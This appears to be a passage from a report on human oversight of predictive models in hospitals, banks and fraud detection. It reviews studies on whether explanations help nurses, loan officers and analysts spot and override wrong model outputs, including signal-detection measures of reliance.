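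*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes a sepsis model whose designers put a nurse between the model and the doctor. The nurse belonged to the hospital's rapid response team, which handles emergencies on the wards, and watched the emergency department's patients on a tablet. When the model marked a patient as high-risk, or the patient already met the criteria for sepsis, the nurse telephoned the emergency doctor, who made the diagnosis. If the doctor agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracked whether staff completed each step.

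The nurses saw colours rather than the numerical score, which was probably wise. Patients were shown in red if their score was above 60%, but only 20% of the alerts at that threshold were correct, so anyone who read the score as a probability would have greatly overestimated the danger. Nurses could avoid that mistake by treating red as a reason to look more closely.

### Explaining the patient instead of the model

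The developers of the sepsis model did not try to explain individual scores. Treatment is largely the same whatever has caused the sepsis, and experts disagree about how to define the condition. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that clinical leaders were willing to give up interpretability for better performance. Doctors also rely on blood tests without knowing exactly how the laboratory runs them.

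*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) draws on interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. Some doctors still asked why a patient who looked well was rated high-risk, and the nurses could not tell them. One nurse said she knew only which colour the computer had given the patient.

Many of the nurses got round this by reading the patient's notes, test results and history before they rang the doctor. They could then say, for example, that the patient had come in with a cough and had already received antibiotics. The designers had not planned this step. It gave the doctor independent evidence about whether the patient had sepsis, though it did not explain why the model had raised the alert. Similarly, if a bank's explanation team cannot find out why a score is high, it could say so and help the officer check the facts in the file.

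Sendak and Futoma's team concluded that a model's outputs need not be explainable, but that clinical decisions still need a justification, and that getting from an output to a justified decision takes a lot of work. Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, call this "repair work" because a new system disrupts how people already cooperate and someone has to repair the disruption. They found that the nurses did most of this work and that it is often hidden and undervalued. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that the nurses used their knowledge of staff schedules and asked doctors how they were to judge their mood. The nurses also waited to discuss several patients in one call and avoided calling just before a shift change.

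### When a nurse and a doctor disagree

These tactics led doctors to consider the alerts. Doctors told Sandhu that they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a person on the phone. Even those who did not trust an alert said that they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. But some resented the interruption, particularly when the nurse had nothing new to tell them. One doctor had noticed that a call seemed to come about an hour after he ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, when he was already considering that diagnosis.

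His guess was plausible, because the model did take account of whether doctors had ordered certain tests or treatments. He had worked out for himself a piece of global explanation that would have been worth giving to every doctor in the department. If some alerts mainly reflect a doctor's own suspicion, that doctor should not treat them as a second opinion. Similarly, a bank's fraud score could rise because an analyst has just restricted the account, and an analyst who didn't know this might take the higher score as confirmation.

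The nurses also had much less authority than the doctors. According to MIT, Kellogg found that doctors resisted the tool because they felt it was overriding them, and that the nurses responded by protecting the doctors' autonomy. One nurse told Sandhu that she did not argue if a doctor was unconcerned, since the doctor had seen the patient and she was only looking at a screen. Deferring to the doctor is reasonable when the alert is false, as about four in five high-risk alerts were, but it leaves the mistake uncorrected when the alert is right and the doctor is wrong. An explanation team in a bank would face the same problem if its members were junior to the people they advised.

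Some nurses also felt uncomfortable calling about a patient with little information on file, so they waited for more results. The delay reduced the benefit of the model, which could identify sepsis within the first hour of a patient's visit.

### What the Duke studies can show

Most of this evidence comes from people who helped create Sepsis Watch. The developers wrote the accounts of how they built and introduced it, several of Sandhu's co-authors are named inventors of the model, and four of the 15 people interviewed had helped design the programme. The project team had given the nurses figures on the programme's success, and the nurses were more positive than the doctors. Elish and Watkins, who studied the project as social scientists, give an account of the nurses' burden that is less flattering to it.

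The developers also promoted the system. Respected doctors and nurses recommended it to colleagues as a home-grown solution, and the project team avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in all its presentations. Avoiding the term may have calmed fears of replacement, but it also withheld information that might have made staff more careful. The team did present the model's failures as well as its successes at staff meetings, and stated on the Model Facts label that the model gave no reasons for its scores. A team can encourage people to use a model and still be honest about its faults, though the two aims will sometimes conflict.

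Sendak and Futoma's team believe that staff trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience. That would be a move towards appropriate reliance, but they give no figures. The early studies also did not report whether patients did better. Before the launch, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received three key steps within three hours. Sendak and Ratliff's team planned to compare this with the rate after the launch, partly because nurses and doctors who had learned the system might have treated patients in a comparison group differently. A before-and-after comparison can show whether care improved, but it cannot separate the effects of the nurses, the model and the extra attention everyone was paying to sepsis.

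### Getting complaints to someone who can act

The Duke nurses had much better ways to reach the developers than the Dutch intelligence officers did. They could send comments through a short survey on the tablet, by email or at regular meetings. A committee of managers, doctors, nurses and IT staff met every month and approved changes. For example, after complaints about unnecessary calls, nurses no longer had to ring a doctor who had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. They also began calling the patient's bedside nurse about treatments that were due, because sending messages through a more senior nurse had not worked well.

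Sandhu and the two Sendak teams list changes to screens, telephone calls and responsibilities, but mention no change to the model in response to doctors' complaints that it gave too much weight to blood cultures. Altering a calling procedure is easier than retraining a model, and a team may find that developers adopt only the suggestions that take little work. At the US lender, by contrast, the lawyers could require changes to the model itself.

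An explanation team can help oversight because it can see patterns that individual users cannot. A loan officer may meet one applicant on sick leave in a month and not question an odd score. If 40 officers ring extension 4410 about such applicants, the person answering has good reason to investigate. The bank can then use doubts about single cases to check the model, provided that the person records the calls and can get a developer to look into the pattern. The Dutch intelligence officers had found such patterns but had no one to report them to who was willing to listen.

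### Filtering and dependence

Filtering a model's alerts before staff see them saves time, but it also hides the filtering team's mistakes. Suppose a team screens 1,000 fraud alerts, sends 200 to the analysts and dismisses 800. If 2% of the dismissed alerts are real frauds, the bank misses 16 frauds. The analysts may never learn about the dismissed alerts, even if they handle their own 200 perfectly.

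Duke limited this risk by initially requiring nurses to speak to the doctor before removing a high-risk patient from the main list. The hospital later openly relaxed this requirement for cases in which the doctor had already acted. The Dutch intelligence officers deleted predictions on their own judgement. They cut the list from an average of 28 time periods and 56 locations to five time periods and two locations, and dropped burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before. This may have removed a lot of noise, but it would also have removed any correct warning that burglars were about to return to a quiet area, which is when a prediction is most useful.

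A bank can check its team's filtering by sending analysts a random sample of the dismissed alerts. In the fraud example, a sample of 100 would have a nearly 90% chance of including at least one of the 16 missed frauds. The analysts should not know which alerts the team dismissed, or they might assume those were harmless.

Relying on a team can also make mistakes more damaging. If one loan officer wrongly decides that sick leave is just like parental leave, the damage is limited to her own files, but the same mistake by the explanation team can spread across the bank. If 200 officers each approved five applicants with a 14% risk on the team's advice, the bank could expect to lose £240,000, based on the earlier average loss of £240 a loan.

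The team can guard against this by dividing each answer into what the model did, what the old loans show and what the team thinks. For the man on sick leave, it would tell the officer that his reduced pay raised the score from 8% to 14%, that 27 of 200 similar borrowers defaulted, and that it thinks she should follow the recommendation. She could then question any part of the answer. The Dutch managers received only the opinion, with nothing to show that the model had played little part in it.

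Their silence was also easy to misread, because managers may stop asking questions either when they understand a model or when they stop paying attention to it. If calls to extension 4410 fall from 40 a month to five, a bank can't assume that its officers have learned how the model works. It would have to test them, for example by asking them to predict how the score would change if an applicant returned to full pay.

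## Whether explanations produce understanding

Asking loan officers whether they understand a credit model may give a very different result from testing them. They can feel that an explanation has made the model clear and still be unable to predict its next score or notice when it is wrong. The case for explaining the model depends on officers actually understanding it, so a bank can't rely on their own reports.

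### Measuring understanding

A bank could test a loan officer's understanding in several ways, using the example of the applicant whose predicted risk was 40%, with Shapley values of 12 points for high debt and 18 for missed payments.

| Measure | Question for the officer | How to mark the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of understanding | How well do you understand this model, from 1 to 7? | There is no right answer, only her rating. |
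| Predicting the output | What risk will the model give the next applicant? | Compare her guess with the model's output. |
| Knowing what would change it | What risk would the model give this man without the high debt? | The answer is 22%. Subtracting the Shapley value gives 28%, which is wrong. |
| Spotting a fault | Is this recommendation wrong, and if so, why? | Use cases with known errors. |

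Simulation error is |m − u|, where m is the model's output and u is the user's guess of that output. If the model outputs 22% and an officer guesses 28%, the error is 6 points. Researchers average this error over many cases.

An officer who can accurately predict the model's outputs may still miss its faults. She might correctly predict that the model will give a woman on parental leave a 14% risk, without realising that 14% is too high. To spot that, the officer has to know something about parental pay as well as about the model.

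### The illusion of understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overrate how well they understand things like tides and rainbows, and rate their understanding lower once they have to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people reading Shapley values.

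The participants played private lenders on a loan website. A model made of 100 decision trees estimated each borrower's default risk from seven facts. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests at a time, with red shading on facts that had raised the risk and blue on those that had lowered it. Participants could call up more requests, or invent a borrower and see the score. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. One group of 107 graduates worked alone online, and a second group of 40 people, recruited through a university, worked while a moderator watched.

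| Time of rating | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the scores | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test, before the results | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing the results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which fifth of the scale a borrower's score would fall in, and two asked for the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Guessing would give about 1.9 right answers. The online group averaged 2.7 and the moderated group 2.9.

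People stayed confident in their understanding after taking the test and became less confident only when they saw their results. The online group then rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation. A bank that tests its officers should therefore show them the answers, or they may stay just as confident. Everyone who took the test had already seen the explanations, so the experiment shows that people overestimated their understanding but not how much the explanations added to it.

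Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest how the illusion forms. They understood the reasons for single cases but struggled to tell which reasons held generally. Some formed rules such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" from fragments, and missed that another fact also mattered. A loan officer who reads 20 local explanations a day could easily form similar rules.

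Researchers still often rely on people's ratings of their own understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that when a language model explained the charts that explanation software produces, average ratings rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. The written explanations may well have helped, but Chromik and colleagues' online participants also reported better understanding and then got most of the test wrong.

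Trust is an even less reliable guide. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six common ways of displaying explanations on the same seven loan recommendations, and reports an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust when models are biased. Someone who understands what a biased model is doing has good reason to trust it less, so a bank that chose the display its staff trusted most might end up with the one that made the bias hardest to notice.

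### Answers that the explanation does not contain

Explanations can also make people feel that they have learned more than they have. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results comparing what people felt they had learned with how they did on a test. Shapley values made people feel that they knew what to change to get a different outcome, but did not significantly improve their ability to identify those changes. Counterfactuals did improve that ability, but they made people worse at working out how the model behaves in general, perhaps because they drew attention to the few facts that a person could change.

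For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that assessed applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw Shapley values, a counterfactual and a curve showing how the score would change as one fact varied. They generally read the information in the explanations correctly, but when they needed something that wasn't there, they often made up an answer without noticing. Some, for instance, took the shape of a curve as evidence of how important that fact was.

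More explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes, whether a dashboard showed them or a chatbot chose a suitable one. Someone who already has an answer has little reason to look for another, so Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that first tells the user that the explanation can't support the conclusion, says why, and then offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise what an explanation left out.

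An explanation team could do the same. If an officer calls to ask how far a score will fall when the applicant clears his debt, the team should first tell her that the "+12 points" on her screen doesn't answer that question, then give her the right figure. Otherwise she may misread the next Shapley value in the same way.

### A clear model whose mistakes are harder to see

A bank could try to avoid these problems by showing staff the model itself, if it is simple enough. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that multiplied each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and added up the results.

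Participants saw a model that used either two facts about each apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. They saw either the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, or only the predicted price. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so for nearly every apartment only the presentation differed.

People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw none. A bank that shows its officers dozens of weights from a logistic regression could therefore make them worse at predicting the model's output.

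The model also ignored how the number of bathrooms compares with the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. At a weight of $350,000 per bathroom, the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. In the first experiment, people who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who could not, and the same happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices.

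In the third experiment, people estimated every price for themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw its weights did no worse than the others. In the fourth, the researchers added a red warning for some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but did about as well as everyone else with it.

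Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people missed the odd layout because the weights overloaded them with information. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, but the fourth experiment used only the two-fact model, and two weights are not much to take in. People may instead have checked that the sum was right and taken that as a sign that the price was right too. The experiments covered only one kind of model and one task, and the participants were lay people.

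### The FCA's experiment on credit decisions

The FCA found something similar when it tested explanations of credit decisions. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment in which 8,860 UK adults imagined that they had applied for a credit card. They read a profile of themselves and a message from the lender, then accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for each correct answer. The decisions came from a small decision tree that the researchers had built from credit files.

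Each person saw one of four types of explanation:

- The data list gave all six facts available to the algorithm, the average for past applicants and the source of each fact. It did not say which facts had mattered.
- The list of reasons gave only the facts that the algorithm had used, how important each one was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application.
- The combined version added averages and sources to the list of reasons.
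- The last version also gave the exact rule, such as rejecting anyone with a debt collection account opened in the past 24 months.

Everyone judged the same five decisions, of which two were right and three were wrongful rejections. One rejection rested on wrong input data, as the lender's message mentioned a debt collection account that was not in the applicant's profile. The other two had flawed logic. In one, the algorithm rejected someone over a single debt collection account, although he earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of his credit limit. In the other, it ignored an income of £280,000.

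The table uses the effect sizes in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025). The first column of figures gives results for people who saw the data list. The other columns show how many percentage points higher or lower the result was with each other explanation, after adjustment for age and sex.

| Result | Data list | Reasons | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly | 82.1% | −2.6 | −3.7 | −7.5 |
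| Accepted the correct approval | 96.3% | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Accepted the correct rejection | 93.6% | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Challenged the wrong input data | 92.5% | +2.4 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| Challenged over-reliance on one fact | 76.8% | −5.7 | −6.2 | −17.9 |
| Challenged the ignored income | 51.3% | −11.4 | −14.9 | −19.9 |
| Knew which change would most help the applicant | 67.5% | +18.3 | +15.6 | +17.8 |
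| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72.3% | +5.9 | +4.3 | +4.1 |

The differences for the two correct decisions and the 0.4-point difference for wrong input data could be due to chance. The other differences are statistically significant.

The data list made the wrong input slightly harder to spot, probably because people had six facts to check instead of one. But it helped them challenge flawed logic, where the differences were much larger. People who saw the reasons were more confident and better at saying what would change the decision, but worse at noticing that the decision was wrong. A bank that tested only whether people could say what would change the decision would conclude that the reasons had worked.

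### Why the rule made people worse

The two combined versions differ only in whether they include the rule, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence of the rule's effect. Adding the rule lowered correct challenges by about 12 points for over-reliance on one fact, 5 points for the ignored income and 2 points for the wrong input. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the rule check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it is sensible. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not design the experiment to show why the explanations had different effects.

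The data list may have done better simply because it put the neglected fact, the applicant's income, in front of people. In the two cases of flawed logic, it was the only explanation that displayed the income, next to an average of £43,166. People with the other explanations could also find the income in the profile, but they had to remember to look there. If this explains the list's advantage, a bank could show its officers the reasons for a score together with the important facts that the model did not use.

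Many people who challenged a decision could not say what was wrong with it. In the case of the ignored income, 61% of the successful challengers who had the data list picked the right fault from a menu, against 44% of those who had the rule. About 31% of everyone given the data list both challenged the decision and named the fault, against about 14% of everyone given the rule. When the fault was over-reliance on one fact, few people in any group named it correctly, but most of the others chose the very similar answer that the algorithm had ignored something.

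The last decision may also not have been wrong. The applicant with the £280,000 income had made a late payment, was using 80% of his credit limit and had paid off only 2% of his credit. A cautious lender might turn him down, and some participants may have accepted the rejection for that reason. Every group also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four is better than none.

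### From consumers to staff

The FCA's participants were consumers judging decisions about themselves, and the percentages would be different for loan officers. The consumers could easily spot the wrong input because the researchers had told them to treat their profile as true. An officer who sees a debt collection account in a credit file might have to ask the applicant, or look for a second record, before she could tell that it was an error.

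Loan officers should be better at challenging flawed logic than the experiment's participants, because they know more about lending. Short lessons on machine learning also helped people who were already good at the task most. But three of the five decisions in the experiment were wrong, and the researchers had warned everyone that the algorithm could make errors. An officer whose model is right nine times in ten has less reason to check each case closely, and probably less time.

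The effect of the rule seems the most likely to carry over to staff. An officer who reads that the model declined someone over a debt collection account can check that the account exists and close the file, just as the consumers did. Even experts can make this kind of mistake. Chromik and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists took explanation charts at face value and missed problems in the data and the model.

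### What finance professionals report

Research with finance professionals has mostly asked them what they need. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people between April and November 2025. They were interested in business users, but eight of the 20 were developers or technical project managers, only two were non-technical managers, and the rest were analysts and senior leaders.

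The interviewees ranked accuracy, compliance, cost, speed and ease of understanding. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that any system had to meet. Ease of understanding decided whether staff would use it. One developer had shown SHAP charts to his bank's business team, who were used to regression coefficients and could not follow the charts. The model predicted credit risk from unusual inputs, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. He ended up sorting the inputs by hand according to whether their effect was linear, inverse or complex.

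That translation is sensible. It loses detail, but the "complex" label at least warns people not to assume that raising an input always moves the score in the same direction. Another interviewee used language models to explain Shapley values in plainer words, and a third stressed that such output needs constant manual checking.

Nobody tested whether the business team understood the sorted list better than the charts. Evite and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabharwal and colleagues in which SHAP explanations increased finance managers' trust, but managers can trust a model more without understanding it better. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One called the SHAP chart "too difficult for me", and two thought such explanations might mislead people. These accounts show that many professionals find the charts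 hard to read, but not how well staff would understand a better explanation.

### Knowing when to distrust a model, and knowing why

A loan officer needs to know when to doubt a model's scores, but she may not need to understand the model itself. She doesn't have to predict the scores, because they appear on her screen. One expert in *The explanation dialogues* thought that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". Evite and colleagues similarly argue that business users rarely need to know the full mechanics of a model, and instead need something they can use to make and justify a decision.

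The apartment experiments partly support this view. People corrected the price more when the red warning said that the apartment was unusual and that they should take this into account, although it did not explain the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that software could give such warnings automatically, using a second model to detect cases unlike the first model's training data. A bank could do this without teaching its officers about Shapley values.

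But someone has to know which warnings to give. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew to test apartments with too many bathrooms because they could see from the model's weights that it would overvalue them. A bank also needs people who understand its model well, but they could be developers or an explanation team rather than loan officers.

Automatic warnings would also miss some faults. If the model isn't told that an applicant is on parental leave, the data it receives about her could be the same as for anyone else on a low income, so software that looks for unusual inputs would have nothing to flag. An officer can catch the error if she knows one small fact about how the model works, which is that it treats reduced pay as permanent.

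Knowing why the model fails also helps her judge where a warning stops applying, but it can't settle every case. For example, it gave her reason to doubt the score of the applicant on sick leave, but she needed someone to check the old loans, which showed that his score was about right.

Loan officers therefore seem to need the reason behind each warning and a list of important facts the model does not receive. They have much less use for the model's weights or exact rules, which made people worse at spotting faults in both the apartment and the credit card experiments. To check whether the reasons are worth teaching, a bank could give half its officers the warning about parental leave alone and the other half the warning with its reason, then test both groups on old files from people on sick leave, career breaks and permanently low pay.

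## Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

A loan officer who understands why the model overrates the risk of applicants on parental leave still has to override the score for the right applicants and follow it for everyone else. The usual argument for explanations rests on the assumption that understanding leads staff to do this. Researchers can test that assumption directly by giving people outputs that the researchers know are wrong and counting how many they reject.

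### Two override rates

Describing appropriate reliance requires both the share of wrong outputs that a person overrides, which should be high, and the share of right outputs that she overrides, which should be low. In the running example, 100 of the model's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Suppose an officer overrides 30 of the wrong recommendations and 90 of the 900 right ones. She is three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, so she has some skill. But she makes 160 errors by following 70 wrong recommendations and rejecting 90 right ones. She would have made 100 by following the model every time.

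Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so her overrides reduce errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If she overrides 30% of the wrong recommendations, she can override only about 3% of the right ones before her overrides add more errors than they remove.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and propose studying this with signal detection theory. Psychologists use the theory to study judgments based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint stimulus was present. It separates sensitivity (how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from response bias (how readily they report an error on a given amount of evidence). Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*,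 describe the criterion, a common measure of response bias, as a point on a scale of evidence. An officer checking a model's output overrides it when her evidence that it is wrong passes that point.

Let H be the share of wrong outputs she overrides (the hit rate) and F the share of right outputs she overrides (the false-alarm rate). Then sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion, c, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

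c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28. The officer's sensitivity is therefore 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76, and her criterion is 0.90. Someone who overrides at random has a sensitivity of zero. A higher criterion means she wants more evidence before she overrides.

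If the bank adds an explanation to her screen, it could make her defer to the model more or help her spot its errors.

| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Total errors | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 30 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 160 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| After, if she defers more | 10 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 108 | 0.77 | 1.67 |
| After, if she detects errors better | 30 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 79 | 1.80 | 1.43 |

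If she defers more, her errors fall by a third, and a bank that measured only accuracy would call the explanation a success. But she now catches 10 wrong recommendations instead of 30, and she is no better at telling which ones are wrong. Her errors fall only because she overrides fewer recommendations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that accuracy mixes sensitivity with response bias.

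Changing her criterion alone would help this officer very little, so she needs greater sensitivity to beat the model by a useful margin. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs, an officer with a sensitivity of 0.76 and the best criterion would make about one fewer error per 8,000 applications than if she always followed the model.

The best criterion also depends on what each error costs. Because a default costs the bank nine times what a good loan earns, overriding approvals pays off if more than one in ten of the applicants affected would have defaulted. Overriding rejections pays off only if more than nine in ten would have repaid. A bank might reasonably want its officers to question approvals more readily than rejections.

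An explanation can raise sensitivity only if it draws attention to something that differs between wrong and right outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, says overseers must first be able to notice such cues. Poorly designed screens, too little time and gaps in training can prevent this.

### When people and the model are equally good

Many early experiments could not show whether participants were detecting a model's errors or simply deferring to it, because the model was much more accurate than they were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several examples. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the model's help raised people's accuracy from 51% to 75%, but the model alone scored 87%.

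Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants who judged reviews earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%, so nobody could win the bonus by copying the model.

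Some participants saw only the model's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the model, and for logic questions it was a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the recommendation and confidence got 89% right, compared with 84% for the model alone and 82% for people alone. Those who also saw the highlighted words got 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. For the reviews, explanations prepared by a person did no better than those from software.

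The flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They were deferring to the model more, as in the second row of the table. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the model's mistakes there and had learned to rely on it less.

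In another test, people saw the evidence for both answers whenever the model was unsure. They agreed with those recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting a recommendation helps only if people then choose the right answer, and they still had to catch the cases in which the model was confident and wrong.

Lending experiments have found similar deference. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) reports that explanations made people accept more of a biased model's decisions even when they had noticed the bias.

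For a bank, the useful test is whether an explanation adds anything to the calibrated default probability that the officer already sees.

### Professional fraud analysts

Participants recruited online might use explanations badly because the task is new to them. Two experiments with the fraud-detection company Feedzai avoided this problem by recruiting three professional fraud analysts who already used its software. The analysts reviewed real past payments to an online retailer, mostly ones with medium risk scores. The retailer's system automatically approves low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones.

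In the earlier experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts payments of which half were fraudulent. The analysts judged 62% correctly from the payment data alone. When they also saw the model's score, accuracy dropped to 51%, about the same as guessing. Adding an explanation brought it back to between 57% and 60%, depending on the method. This gain of six to nine points over the score alone could have been chance, and the analysts did at least as well with neither the score nor the explanation.

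Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They used these payments' actual fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of meaningless explanation, one listing randomly chosen facts and the other irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts reviewed 500 payments in each condition.

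| What the analysts saw | Frauds caught | Good payments blocked | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Data, score and random facts | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56 |
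| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62 |

TreeInterpreter, like SHAP and LIME, lists the facts that moved the score most. "Revenue lost" is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer. The researchers counted a missed fraud as costing three times the payment's value and a wrongly blocked payment as costing 0.8 times its value.

The score alone saved the analysts 28 seconds a payment and raised their accuracy from 77% to 82%, but the retailer's losses barely changed because the analysts caught no more fraud. None of the three genuine explanation methods reduced losses further. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, and the meaningless explanations did about as well as the genuine ones. The analysts still said they were sure of their decision more often with a genuine explanation (between 27% and 36% of the time) than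 with the score alone (24%).

The published rates also allow a signal detection calculation that treats fraud as the signal and excludes the few payments the analysts passed on. Sensitivity was 1.16 with the score alone and between 0.93 and 1.12 with the genuine explanations. The criterion rose from 0.60 to between 0.71 and 0.85. So the analysts were no better at telling fraud from honest payments with the explanations, and they seem to have wanted more evidence before calling a payment fraud.

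Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the drop in frauds caught could be chance. The analysts worked through the conditions in order, from data alone to explanations, so practice may have affected the results. They saw the meaningless explanations last, and by then they may have learned to ignore explanations altogether. The model was also unsure about most of these payments, so there may have been little for an explanation to reveal. Even so, the difference between the two experiments shows how much the test conditions matter. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate in the first experiment may have hurt the analysts' performance, because the analysts expected far less fraud.

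### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of such results up to 2023. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI to begin with, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

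These losses make sense if people often cannot tell when the AI is wrong. An officer who is less accurate than the model and overrides it on weak evidence will make the final decisions less accurate, as in the running example. But the average does not isolate the effect of explanations. The standard is also demanding, because a person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than people alone.

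*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work continuously, using AI agents to find and screen new experiments, extract the results and add them to the analysis with little human involvement. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, human-AI combinations now perform 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. Three more years of research have not reversed the result, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that combinations have become worse, because the intervals for the two analyses overlap and the sets of experiments differ. If models keep improving faster than the people who check them, the gap could well grow, because combinations tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the person.

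*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a more hopeful view. It says combinations reliably do better when people and AI judge separately and a formula combines their answers. The difficulty arises when people see the AI's output and have to decide what to do with it. The paper calls for researchers to pay more attention to how people learn from working with AI. Loan officers rarely find out how their decisions turned out, so they have few chances to learn this way.

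### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

If people judge better before seeing a model's recommendation, a bank could ask its officers to decide first and show them the recommendation afterwards. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before they follow a model.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the main source of carbohydrate 75% of the time. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, which it explained by showing the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. When it was wrong, the main source was missing from its list, so a careful person could notice the error by comparing the list with the photograph.

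Some participants saw all this at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the AI's suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing.

| Result for picking the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
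| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

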